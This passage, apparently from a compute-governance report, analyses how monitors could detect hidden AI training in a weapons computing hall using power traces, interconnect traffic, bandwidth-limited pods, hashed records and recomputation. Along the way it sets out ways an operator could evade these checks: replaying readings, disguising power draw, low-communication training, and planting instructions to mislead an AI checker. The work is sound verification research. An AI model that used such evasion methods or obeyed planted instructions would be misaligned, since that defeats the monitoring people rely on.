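Kimpson and colleagues tested their method on a program that isn't AI but has a cycle like that of training. They tried three decision rules, one of which combined eight features of the power trace. Each rule classified the program as training in at least 97% of cases. They had made the program's power trace by softening the transitions in their own model of training, so it was bound to look similar. The test shows what would happen if a physics code had such a cycle, but not how many physics codes do.

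### Whether the monitor can trust the readings

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored", especially when training uses many GPUs. Scher and Thiergart, in a 2024 report also from MIRI, judged that a state could easily fake signals of this kind. The two pairs have different opponents in mind, so they disagree less than it seems.

The evader in the experiment writes programs with PyTorch, a standard software library for AI, and can't change the readings. Scher and Thiergart assume a state that can run any code to shape the chip's activity. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they didn't test custom low-level GPU programs, which might control that activity more finely. Weapons laboratories employ people who are very good at writing such programs, so Scher and Thiergart's assumption seems safer for a defence hall.

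Even the experiment's good results depend on genuine readings. Rahman and Tajdari want three protections against a facility's owner. The chip must deliver its readings by a route that the owner's software can't alter. It must also sign them with a key built into the hardware, in a way that reveals whether someone is replaying old readings. The monitoring program must prove when it starts that nobody has replaced it, for example with a version that labels everything as inference.

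Secure hardware beside or inside the chip might provide this, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* notes that the tamper-resistant options don't exist yet. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that without them, no improvement to the classifier would catch an operator who replayed old readings.

An independent power meter would make a chip's readings harder to fake. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests checking a chip's other readings against its power use, because power use is difficult to falsify without physical changes. Rahman and Tajdari tested a similar idea with a household smart plug on a desktop computer. For undisguised work, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each watt that the GPU reported, with a typical error of 38 watts. The plug also revealed some disguises by picking up heavy CPU use, which the GPU's own readings couldn't show.

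Matching power draw doesn't prove that a chip did the same work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* reports measurements on Nvidia A100s in which the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the number format. An operator can therefore run the declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the energy saved for something else. In the worst case, the power record couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in its declared format. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work may use a faster format. One schedule built to match the expected energy hid work equal to at least 0.41 times that maximum.

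If the monitor can also rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the limit falls to 0.059 in the best case. For 20,000 H100s declared as doing 16-bit work, that fraction would be about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. This would rule out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within the year, but not one of 10²⁴.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe measures electrical current instead of relying on the chip's own readings. It also did better than telemetry against a disguise that had been among the hardest for telemetry to detect. Their classifier caught 48–88% of the training disguised this way when it had been trained only on other disguises, and at least 98% with an extra rule that checks for the optimizer's update. But a monitor would need a probe deep inside the hall on every chip she wanted to judge. Most of their 25 non-AI workloads were single operations repeated in a loop, such as sorting numbers or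 copying memory, so they provide little evidence about how the classifier would handle a full simulation.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared and colleagues look for patterns in timing and memory use that depend on how busy a GPU is and that a monitor could observe without trusting the chip, its software or the computer that controls it. These patterns could expose an operator who falsely claims that a chip is idle. In a weapons computing hall, however, the operator openly runs the chips at full load, and the dispute is about what they are computing. The measurements also have to run on the operator's own machine, and few laboratories would want foreign code on a classified computer.

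### Recording the permitted work first

Scher and Thiergart propose countering faked signals by recording a baseline. The monitor gets temporary access to the operator's code and hardware, and records the chips' activity while they run the permitted programs. After that access ends, the monitor investigates whenever the activity differs from the recordings. An operator hiding training then has to make it look like one of a few known programs, which is much harder than making it look unlike training.

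Kimpson's detector works this way. He tested it with a small language model, whose permitted work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in ways new to the detector. When he hid training in short episodes among permitted work, the detector typically took three seconds to raise an alarm. It raised no false alarms in about half an hour of generating text, but the test was too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour.

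The recordings have to cover every permitted program and span several days. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it. When the baseline came from about four minutes of one session, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

This may be manageable for a company that serves a few language models. But a weapons laboratory runs many kinds of calculation, and a physics program's power profile can change when only its grid size changes, as MILC's did. A new material model or a software update might have the same effect. The monitor would have to keep returning to make new recordings, or accept alarms whenever the physicists tried something new.

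The inspector also has to know what the chips are running while she records the baseline, because training during the recording can leave the detector unable to recognize training later. Temporary access to the code would help, but a weapons laboratory can't allow it, since even brief access could reveal a lot about a warhead. Kimpson compares the baseline to the reference object used in some methods of warhead inspection, where the hard part is showing that the object is genuine.

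Without seeing any weapons code, a monitor can ask the operator to run a known training program and check whether the detector flags it. This exposes a detector that has stopped working altogether. But in Kimpson's tests, a detector blinded to one kind of hidden training still caught ordinary training more than 99% of the time. A good check would need a training program that closely resembled the permitted work, and such a program is hard to write without seeing that work.

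An alarm from this kind of detector means only that the chip is doing something that wasn't recorded in the baseline. When Kimpson ran non-AI programs that weren't in the baseline, his detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time. In a weapons hall, the alarm would sound whenever the laboratory started using a new code. The laboratory could prevent this by having the code recorded beforehand, but the recording would reveal the new code to the foreign government slightly earlier than the alarm would have.

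## Interconnect traffic and limits on bandwidth

A state can disguise a chip's power draw, but training a frontier model still requires thousands of chips to exchange results over the interconnect, the network that links them. Monitors could watch this traffic for signs of training. They could also require links too slow for a large training run, and then they wouldn't need to know what the chips were computing.

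### What the chips send each other

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to divide a large training run among chips. In the familiar one, data parallelism, groups of chips split each batch and then average their gradients, an operation called an all-reduce. In the common ring version, each group cuts its gradients into pieces and passes them to the next group, which adds its own numbers and passes them on. A second pass around the ring delivers the finished sums to every group. Each group therefore sends nearly twice the size of the gradients at every training step.

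Pipeline parallelism puts different layers of the model on different groups of chips. Each group sends its results for a small part of the batch to the group with the next layers, and the gradients later come back. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across chips. It produces so much traffic that developers usually keep it inside one machine, where the traffic doesn't pass through the network's switches.

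Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. For most of that run, 128 chips shared each copy of the model, and a step took about 6.2 seconds. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each group of 128 had to send about 810 gigabytes of gradients per step and receive as much, which is 131 gigabytes a second (GB/s) in each direction.

In a grid simulation, most of the traffic is boundary exchange between chips with adjoining blocks. Each chip usually has the same partners and sends the same amount of data at every time step. The program also computes sums and similar results over the whole grid. To choose the next time step, for example, it may find the shortest safe step across all cells, which takes one number from every chip. This is also an all-reduce, but of 8 bytes instead of hundreds of gigabytes.

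Simulations that use Fourier transforms send far more. A three-dimensional transform works along one direction at a time, and each chip needs complete lines of the grid in that direction. Before the next direction, the chips must redistribute the whole grid in a step called a transpose, in which every chip may send a piece of its data to every other. Monte Carlo simulations, by contrast, may need hardly any messages because they follow many random particles independently.

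### Recognising programs from their messages

Computing centres became interested in these patterns, as they did in power traces, because a user can easily rename a forbidden program. In *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, Peisert (2010) looked for a way to tell from a program's communication and computation whether it was the one the user had requested time to run.

*Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns* (Whalen, Engle and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea on 328 logs from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The logs covered 19 programs, including one that calculates how neutrons travel through material, as a warhead simulation must. A software library had recorded every call the programs made to MPI, the standard system for sending messages between the parts of a supercomputer program. The researchers calculated what share of each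 part's calls were sends, receives and so on. They treated two runs as the same program if at least about half of the corresponding parts had a statistically similar mix of calls.

This method matched 92.3% of the pairs of runs that came from the same program and wrongly matched 0.5% of the others. Comparing exactly which parts of a program sent messages to which others found only 26.6% of the true matches, because a program may communicate differently when its input or the number of chips changes. Many programs also have a phase in which every part exchanges data with every other, which makes their connection maps look alike.

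*Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations* (Whalen, Peisert and Bishop, 2012) describes a larger test, which used 1,681 logs from 29 programs. The best classifiers identified the program from a single log entry with a combined precision and recall score of 88%. That score may be somewhat too high, since entries from the same run could apparently end up in both the training and the test data. Most of the mistakes were between programs that use the same kind of algorithm or the same mathematical library. These mistakes wouldn't matter much to a monitor, who only needs to know that a program is a simulation.

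But neither study included AI training, and both relied on logs written inside the programs, which the operator of a defence hall could fake. A monitor with her own equipment at the switches would record the size and time of each transfer and the chips involved, but not the names of the calls, which the smaller study's more accurate method needed.

LLMPrism uses only data that the switches can record. Since October 2024 it has run on a commercial training platform with hundreds of users, where the owner doesn't know how customers have set up their jobs. It first groups the chips that exchange data within a minute, and uses the known layout of the hall to add the connections inside each machine. It then looks for the longer gaps in each pair of chips' traffic that separate training steps. If a pair's transfers within a step are usually all the same size, LLMPrism labels them as pipeline traffic.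 Otherwise, it labels them as gradient averaging.

From one minute of traffic, LLMPrism identified every training job and how the job divided its work. It reconstructed when each step began and ended with an error of less than 0.3%. However, the platform runs only language-model training, so LLMPrism never had to tell training from anything else. It would probably group the chips of a physics simulation just as easily. It might even label the simulation's boundary exchange as pipeline traffic, since each pair of neighbours tends to send the same amount every time. But the simulation would lack the huge exchange of gradients at the end of each step, and that difference could well be enough to recognise ordinary training.

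As with power traces, a monitor could prepare for simulations by studying open programs. *Leveraging Caliper and Benchpark to Analyze MPI Communication Patterns* (2025) measures communication in three open scientific programs, AMG2023, Kripke and Laghos. It marks phases such as boundary exchange in the code, then records the sizes, sources and destinations of the messages in each phase.

### What the traffic would give away

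Messages can reveal a lot about a simulation even to someone who can't read their contents. Suppose each chip holds a cube of 512 × 512 × 512 cells with ten 8-byte quantities per cell. Each boundary message then carries 512 × 512 × 80 bytes, or 21 megabytes. A rival who guesses the number of quantities can work out the resolution from this size, just as they could from a memory reading. Which chips exchange messages shows how the program divides up space, and the number of small global sums in a time step may show how many iterations the equation solver needed.

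The traffic can depend on the object being simulated as well as on the program. Whalen and Peisert's group found that NAMD, a program that simulates molecules, communicated in a different pattern when the molecules were arranged differently. Some physics codes add cells where a shock wave passes, and the changing message sizes might then show roughly when the shock reached different parts of a warhead. Whalen and colleagues mention that their classifier could be used to catch people who run classified codes on unclassified machines. A foreign government could use the same method to identify a weapons laboratory's codes, as it could with power traces.

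Coarser readings are less dangerous but can still reveal something about a job. Cankur, in *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* (2026), used network-card counters from the Perlmutter supercomputer to predict which jobs would run unusually slowly. The first eight minutes of a job were often enough. Cankur needed the scheduler's records to find out which jobs were comparable, so the counters didn't identify the programs by themselves.

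Reading the contents of the messages would be far worse for the laboratory. The boundary messages contain the density, pressure and temperature along every surface where two blocks meet. Together they form slices through the simulated warhead at every time step, and a physicist who knew the equations could use them to calculate much of what lies in between. Encryption would prevent a foreign device from reading the values, but it wouldn't hide the size or timing of the messages.

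Baker and colleagues propose devices that intercept the data passing between chips so that it can be checked against the operator's declarations. But they list the analysis as an open problem. Nobody has yet shown how to verify, even with all of that data, that a cluster ran only the workload its operator claimed. The laboratory would therefore give up its most sensitive data for a method that might not settle the question.

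### Pods with slow links between them

A limit on bandwidth avoids most of this exposure, because the monitor only has to check the equipment. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues suggested in 2024 that manufacturers could build chips in fixed sets that communicate quickly only with each other. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to existing chips, which would be grouped into "pods" of, for example, 128 chips, with slow links connecting each pod to the outside.

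They designed this for data centres that claim to be running finished language models. Inference sends only text in and out of a pod, while data-parallel training sends gradients for the whole model. For a model like Llama, they estimate that a pod doing inference needs at most about 85 kilobytes a second, or roughly 1.5 million times less than the 131 GB/s for training. They then assume that a cheat could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which reduces the need to 13.1 megabytes a second. To make even this kind of training about a hundred times slower, they suggest a limit of 1 megabit a second, or 125 kilobytes. (Network speeds are usually in bits, and a byte has eight.)

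Someone trying to evade a bandwidth limit might switch to pipeline parallelism, which needs to send only the intermediate results for each piece of text. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a chain of 128 pods could then process about 12 tokens a second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, whereas Llama's training processed 2.6 million tokens a second.

Loading the Llama model into a pod at 1 megabit a second would take 75 days, so the links would have a physical switch that allows full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors and cameras would monitor the switch's position. Each pod might also need a metal enclosure to block radio signals, since a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for some kinds of distributed training. Scher and Thiergart rate the whole arrangement as highly feasible within two years.

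Pod size limits what the scheme can enforce. At the training speed assumed in the draft agreement, a pod of 128 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months without sending any data outside the pod. Slow links between pods therefore don't help enforce the draft's ban unless the pods are much smaller. The links matter for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take one pod 25 years.

### The same limit on a simulation

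A defence hall would need to be exempt from these limits or have much higher ones, because simulations also need fast links. As an illustrative example, suppose the hall trains a model with 70 billion parameters and stores each gradient in 2 bytes. The gradients take up 140 GB, and in a ring all-reduce each pod sends up to 280 GB per step. Suppose also that each step would take 10 seconds if communication took no time.

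Suppose the same pod runs a simulation with the 512-cell cubes described above. If its 128 cubes form a 4 × 4 × 8 box, 160 of their faces are on the outside. At 21 megabytes per face, the pod sends about 3.4 GB per time step, roughly one-eightieth of what it sends per training step. But a time step might take only half a second, in which case the simulation sends 6.7 GB per second. The training run sends 28 GB per second, only about four times as much.

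If traffic leaving the pod is limited to 1.25 GB/s, sending the gradients takes 224 seconds, so the training step grows from 10 seconds to 234, or about 23-fold. The boundary exchange takes 2.7 seconds, so the simulation's time step grows about 6-fold. The limit slows training more than the simulation, but a weapons laboratory would hardly accept a machine that took six months to do a one-month calculation, and the slowdown in training would still be far short of a hundredfold.

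The slowdown depends on how well the laboratory arranges its work. If the program assigned blocks to pods at random, nearly every boundary message would leave its pod, and each time step would take about 27 times as long. Laboratories already try to keep neighbouring blocks close together, partly to save energy. A Livermore project led by Abhinav Bhatele puts the energy needed to fetch data over the network at 128 to 576 picojoules, compared with 30 to 45 for an arithmetic operation.

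Simulations that fit inside one pod wouldn't slow down. In this example a pod holds 17 billion cells, which is a big calculation. A laboratory that repeats a medium-sized simulation hundreds of times with different inputs could give each pod its own run. The 139-billion-cell tin simulation on El Capitan would fill just over eight such pods, but it used 8,192 chips, so running it on that few pods would make it much slower.

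Limits on traffic between pods would hinder codes based on Fourier transforms most. To transpose a single quantity stored as 16-byte complex numbers, the pod may have to send other pods nearly all of the roughly 275 GB it holds. That is about as much data as the gradients of the 70-billion-parameter model, and a code may do several transposes per time step. Any limit on volume that blocked the training run would also block this kind of physics simulation.

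Giving each pod fast links only to its neighbors would be enough for the grid codes' boundary exchange, but it would also be enough for a ring all-reduce, in which each group sends data only to the next one.

### Training that hardly communicates

All these figures assume that the pods average their gradients at every step, but pods can communicate less often. In DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, each pod trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps. The pods then combine their parameter changes and continue from the result. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes DiLoCo as training on "islands" of poorly connected computers, and compares it with the older practice of merging separately trained models. If the pods combine their changes every 100 steps, they send 100 times less data.

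The table adds such a method to the example, using Scher and Thiergart's assumptions of 100 steps between exchanges and hundredfold compression. It shows how many times longer the work takes if the chips wait during each exchange.

| Limit per pod | Ordinary training | Low-communication training | Grid simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 GB/s (10 gigabits) | 23 | 1.002 | 6 |
| 12.5 megabytes/s (100 megabits) | 2,200 | 1.2 | 540 |
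| 125 kilobytes/s (1 megabit) | 220,000 | 23 | 54,000 |

A limit of 1.25 GB/s makes the simulation six times slower but barely slows low-communication training. At 1 megabit a second, the training takes 23 times as long, while a single time step of the simulation that normally takes half a second takes seven and a half hours. The table leaves out the computing power wasted when the copies of the model drift apart, and this waste grows with the number of pods.

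Physics simulations can't use this method, because updating a cell next to a boundary requires its neighbour's current values. If those values are 100 steps old, the simulated shock wave goes wrong. The program could exchange thicker layers of cells less often, but that wouldn't reduce the total amount of data. Training can tolerate the delay because many different sets of parameters make an equally good model, and the copies only have to end up at the same good set.

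The main question is whether low-communication training works for large models. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, thinks it largely does. The best recent evidence is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model whose developers compressed the exchanged data 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. In 2024, the closest comparison Scher and Thiergart could find was a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

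Rahman used a simulator to estimate how large a training run a developer could complete within two years by linking small, unregistered clusters over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second. Each cluster had the computing power of at most 16 H100s. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needed two clusters and about $1.6 million of hardware. A run of 10²⁵ needed 34 clusters and $31 million, and a run of 10²⁶ needed 4,706 clusters and $3.8 billion. Rahman expects that a developer evading the rules could do better than these extrapolations suggest, but the larger runs go well beyond anything that developers have publicly tried.

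Efficiency falls as the number of separate copies grows. In Rahman's simulator, 101 clusters are about 26% as efficient as the same chips in one place. The hall of 20,000 H100s would have 156 pods. If its efficiency were similar, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take around 220 days instead of 58.

The pods would also avoid one of the worst problems for a cheating developer in Rahman's scenario. A cluster of 16 chips has too little memory for a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for far longer than is efficient. As a result, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model only as good as one from a well-planned run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A pod of 128 H100s has eight times the memory of 16 and could hold a much larger model.

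Newer versions loosen the requirements further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets pods run at different speeds, use different types of chip and drop out when they fail. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies of the model differ slightly, so pods don't have to wait for an exact average. Its reported results range from comparable with the original method's to nearly the same.

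Scher and Thiergart expected this kind of progress. They say the parties can keep lowering the limit, and they doubt that gradients will ever take as little bandwidth to send as text. Rahman's result doesn't directly refute them, since an internet connection of 100 megabits per second is a hundred times faster than the limit they suggest. But their safety margin has shrunk. If the pods in the example exchanged data every 500 steps instead of every 100, the slowdown at 1 megabit per second would fall from 23-fold to about 5-fold. Rahman's formula suggests that the longer interval would reduce useful computing by only about 13% for a model with 250 billion parameters.

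Lowering the bandwidth limit is reasonable for a data centre that only runs language models. It doesn't work for physics, because any limit low enough to stop low-communication training, which needs only 2.8 MB/s, would also stop the simulation in the example, which needs 6.7 GB/s.

Rahman's countermeasures are mostly meant for hidden hardware. They include tracking chips, checking financial records, encouraging whistleblowers, and requiring registration of any cluster with a lot of memory. Chips in a defence hall are already registered. A cap on memory per pod would hinder training there too, but large simulations also need the memory.

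Monitoring interconnect traffic, unlike limiting bandwidth, would let the physicists' simulation run at full speed. It should detect ordinary training, which exchanges enormous volumes of gradients, and so force an operator who is cheating to use a less efficient method. But the low-communication method adds only 0.04% to the simulation's own traffic. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo sends the parameters a part at a time while training continues, so the pods can combine their work without a conspicuous burst of traffic. A monitor who measured volume and timing would be unlikely to detect it, and if the operator encrypted the data, inspecting the contents wouldn't help either.

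Bandwidth limits are more useful in a laboratory that needs fast links only some of the time. The parties could keep the pods nearly disconnected for most of the year and allow full speed for, say, 30 days, when the laboratory would run its biggest simulations. Even if the laboratory used all 30 days for forbidden training, the hall could complete only about half of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A state might be able to finish the other half over the slow links if low-communication training improves enough, so the parties would have to review the allowance regularly.

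## Sealed records and recomputation

A monitor using meters and network sensors has to guess at the work from its side effects. She would learn more if somebody repeated part of the work and checked that the results matched, but a secret program would then have to run under a rival's supervision. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes a way to do the recomputation inside the operator's own facility. The paper was written for language-model data centres and doesn't discuss weapons codes. Cankaya presents it as a draft for other specialists to correct.

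### How the record works

The machines in a data centre communicate with the outside world over optical fibres. In Cankaya's design, a splitter on each fibre sends a copy of the light to a small device called a tap, which belongs to the monitor. The tap cuts the stream into groups of packets and computes a hash of each group, without interpreting the traffic.

A hash is a short string, often 256 bits long, that a public formula computes from data of any size. Changing one bit of the data produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from a good hash, or to find other data with the same hash. The operator keeps the data and sends the monitor only the hashes. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment, because the operator can no longer change the data unnoticed, even though the monitor hasn't seen it.

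The operator also writes a manifest, which lists what its machines were doing and which hashes belong to which job. The monitor's version might contain only labels such as "file download", while a private version holds the details needed to repeat the work. The monitor later challenges some of the hashes at random, which means the operator must feed the matching data into an isolated auditing room on the operator's site. Computers in the room hash the data again to confirm that it is unchanged, repeat the computation, and check whether it was allowed. If nothing is wrong, they might release only the list of challenged hashes.

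Because the challenges come afterwards, the operator can't get away with behaving well only during inspections. The monitor can also recheck old records with better software, so an operator who cheats has to disguise training well enough to pass tests that nobody has written yet.

All this works only if no data can bypass the taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections to block hidden transmissions. These defenses would still allow leaks of a few kilobits a second, because stopping them completely would be much harder. At 8 kilobits a second, a 100-gigabyte model would take more than three years to leak. The paper estimates, from a three-week study, that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster.

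A defence ministry might not need to move the model out of the building, since its staff could use it there. So the taps would have to sit between the machine and the staff's own computers, well inside the secure area.

### Two rivals' computers in one room

Cankaya thinks rival powers have almost no chance of agreeing on a chip that both would trust in a tap or an auditing computer. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya judges that they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

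Cankaya's design therefore lets each side trust only its own chips and uses simple optical parts to control what those chips can receive and send. One kind of splitter is made by fusing the glass cores of two fibres, and an inspector with a microscope can see that it contains no electronics. A data diode is a link that carries light in only one direction.

The operator uses a second splitter to watch the tap's output. As Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the operator can see every bit that goes to the monitor and recompute the hashes from its own copy of the traffic. A malicious tap might still hide a message in the brightness or timing of its light. To prevent this, the operator converts the signal to electricity and back to light, and can also delay it by a random amount. Another splitter returns a copy of the signal to the monitor's tap, which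 checks that the operator hasn't altered the hashes.

The auditing room has at least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the monitor and one by a third party. They receive the same data, and no answer leaves the room unless they all agree. Repeating AI work requires fast accelerators, which are too complex for anyone to vouch for. Each side's small trusted device therefore gives the inputs to an accelerator but withholds the operator's claimed result, so that a rigged accelerator can't copy it.

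A weapons laboratory would have to let one of these computers, built by a rival, read its weapons code unencrypted. The restrictions on the computer's output might hold, but even Cankaya says a leak of a few bits from the auditing room could matter. The laboratory would surely insist on keeping the machine and destroying it after use, so the monitor couldn't examine it later for tampering. She could bring several identical machines and let the laboratory open some, chosen at random, before it admitted the rest.

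The weapons code would be better protected if it ran only on the laboratory's own chips and the monitor's device only compared hashes. But a cheat could fake the record of a simulation that never ran, using meaningless numbers from a short formula. A rigged chip in the auditing room could then detect the job and regenerate the same numbers, so the hashes would match. The monitor needs some assurance that the chip really runs the physics simulation, which is hard to provide if her own equipment never handles the code.

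### Repeating a piece of a warhead simulation

Before a simulation starts, the laboratory would commit to the program, its inputs, its software versions and the chips it will use. The monitor would see the hashes and perhaps the label "simulation". Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitor could then check a physics program by having it rerun from a randomly chosen checkpoint, which should reproduce the next saved checkpoint.

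The taps have to record those states. Cankaya puts them on the links that carry users' requests and answers, because these carry far less data than the links between AI chips or to storage. But a long simulation may send almost nothing over the users' links. Its checkpoints go to storage, so the laboratory would need taps there too, or a program that hashes each checkpoint and sends the hash over a users' link that is already tapped.

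Rerunning whole checkpoints would take a lot of storage and computing time. If El Capitan's simulation of a tin surface stored 20 FP64 quantities per cell, each checkpoint would take up about 22 terabytes. Rerunning one hour of that job would take 8,192 chip-hours. A thousand such reruns a year would keep about 935 chips permanently busy, or 2% of El Capitan.

Grid simulations can be checked with far fewer resources. If a cell's new value depends only on its immediate neighbours, nothing more than ten cells away can affect it within ten steps. To repeat ten steps for one chip's block, the auditing room needs only that block and a surrounding layer ten cells thick. For the 17 million cells on each chip in the tin simulation, the layer adds about 25%, bringing the total to 3.4 gigabytes. At half a second per step, one chip could do a thousand of these checks in less than two hours.

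*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI, dividing training and inference into blocks that depend only on the data at their boundaries, so that a checker can verify each block separately. A physics code would have to hash every chip's cells at regular intervals, and after a challenge the laboratory could recreate the cells by restarting from the last checkpoint. The method fails for equations that link all the cells in a single step, as some radiation calculations do. The auditing room would then have to rerun the whole grid.

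### What the answer has to test

A successful rerun shows that the declared program produces the declared result, but the program might be a training run with a misleading name. A person or other software has to examine what the program does.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to split their training code into separate functions for the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, so that a checker can test each one. A physics laboratory has no reason to write its code that way, and a developer trying to cheat would avoid doing so.

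Cankaya's auditing room could run an AI system that reads the code and data. Agentic Witnessing, a protocol the paper cites, has a language model examine private files and answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This would reveal very little about the files, but someone trying to cheat could hide instructions in them to mislead the model. The laboratory's programs may also contain decades-old, poorly documented code, which could lead the model to answer "unsure", and that would be of little use to the monitor.

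Another test is to change the data deliberately and see how far the effect spreads. Baker and colleagues list such experiments, mostly for AI training, among the ways to expose a false declaration. In a simple grid simulation, changing the pressure in one cell should affect only its neighbours in the next step. In ordinary training, changing one example alters the gradients, and with them nearly all the parameters. The auditing room could make the change and report only whether the effect stayed local. However, honestly declared codes that use Fourier transforms would fail this test. A programmer might also disguise training by spreading each parameter update over many steps, so that every step looked local.

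Because the laboratory may also train small networks, the program in the auditing room would estimate the number of operations in each training job and add up these estimates over the year, including those for further training of the same model. It would output "no" only if the total exceeded the agreed limit.

### How many challenges are enough

Suppose that 0.3% of the machine's time goes to prohibited work, roughly what a 10,000-chip hall would need to break the draft agreement's ban. The monitor picks a chip and a moment at random. She has a 99.7% chance of missing the prohibited work, and with *n* independent challenges and a prohibited share *p*,

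chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For 1,000 challenges, this chance is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. The number of challenges needed for a given chance depends only on the prohibited share of the machine's time. A run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a bigger hall, so the monitor needs more challenges there. The next table shows roughly how many would give the monitor a 95% chance of hitting a run completed within a year, assuming 8-bit training at half the chips' peak speed.

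| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 940 | 93 | 8 |
| 20,000 | 1,900 | 190 | 18 |
| 100,000 | 9,400 | 940 | 93 |

The inspector has to sample the records by chip-hours rather than by job. Otherwise the operator could hide one forbidden job among hundreds of thousands of tiny ones.

The formula also holds only if every challenge that hits a violation exposes it. If the tests detect disguised training only half the time, 1,000 challenges have a 78% chance of catching a 0.3% violation. If they detect it one time in ten, the chance falls to 26%. If the operator has found a disguise that always passes the tests, more challenges don't help.

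Cankaya argues that an imperfect monitoring system can be enough, because a state that cheats in secret has to escape detection every time. The system only has to make the likely consequences of being caught outweigh the expected gain. This argument is reasonable for minor violations, but a state that expected a decisive military advantage from one model might accept a 95% risk of being caught, particularly if it could finish the model before the audit.

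### Accounting for every chip-hour

An operator could declare only genuine simulations, finish them faster than it admits and train a model in the time saved. The monitor therefore has to check that the declared work really needed all the hours claimed for it. One of Baker and colleagues' methods uses the number of declared operations:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak speed the program can reach).

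Training often reaches about half of the chips' peak speed, but a grid simulation might reach only 5%. If the monitor assumed 50%, she would count a tenth of the hours as explained, and an honest laboratory would appear to be hiding training. If she accepted 5% and the laboratory secretly had a version that reached 10%, it could finish the simulation in half the hours and use the rest for training. In the 20,000-chip hall, those hours would allow about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training a year.

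She could time the reruns on the same type of chip, but that would measure only the version the laboratory had handed over. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might pad its code with useless operations or claim the same work more than once. They suggest searching the code for unused calculations and limiting near-duplicates. But a weapons laboratory needs near-duplicates to measure uncertainty, and its old codes probably contain plenty of unintentional inefficiency.

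If the ban is set at 10²⁶ FLOP, the monitor of this hall can leave 16% of the hours unexplained, so a secret 10% speed-up would not free enough time for a banned training run. The draft sets the ban at 10²⁴, which lets her leave only 0.16% of the hours unexplained, and nobody could know the best possible speed of a physics code that precisely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* used power readings and reruns to reach a limit of 5.9%, which is still far too loose for the draft's ban.

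Idle chips are easier to account for. Cankaya suggests filling their memory with random data, then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. A chip that can return them quickly is still holding the data, so it has no room for a model. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. Doing this between jobs would also force anyone cheating to reload the half-trained model past a tap each time.

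### Adding numbers in a different order

A program can give slightly different results when it runs twice, even if nobody has tampered with it. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters. In FP32, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100 million therefore changes nothing, and subtracting 100 million then gives 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. When thousands of chips contribute to one sum, the order may depend on which chip finishes first.

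For language models, Cankaya proposes recording everything that determines the order: the type of chip, the exact parameters, the way the chips divide the work, the software versions and the number of requests the model processes together. Only the last changes while the model is running. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also by Cankaya, reports that common inference programs then give repeatable results without the settings that usually slow them down, as long as they avoid atomic functions, which let many parts of a program add to the same number in whatever order they arrive. In a demonstration with Qwen3 4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, Cankaya used software that imitates a GPU's rounding, so the rerun doesn't need the same kind of chip.

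Training sums gradients across many chips, which can make a run hard to reproduce exactly, and physics codes have their own sources of variation. Programs that follow random particles often add up their results with atomic functions, which don't fix the order of addition. In simulations of turbulent material, a tiny rounding difference can grow until two runs visibly disagree, though a check of only ten steps gives it little time to do so. A laboratory could rewrite its code to add numbers in a fixed order, but this might slow the code, and the physicists would have to validate it again.

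A checker could instead accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* uses hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the stored data, then accepts a recomputed result if its relative error is below a threshold that depends on the number format. With a simulation, the operator could hide other data within that tolerance. If the checker ignored the last ten bits of every number in the tin simulation's checkpoint, those bits could hold 3.5 terabytes, enough for 35 copies of a 100-gigabyte model.

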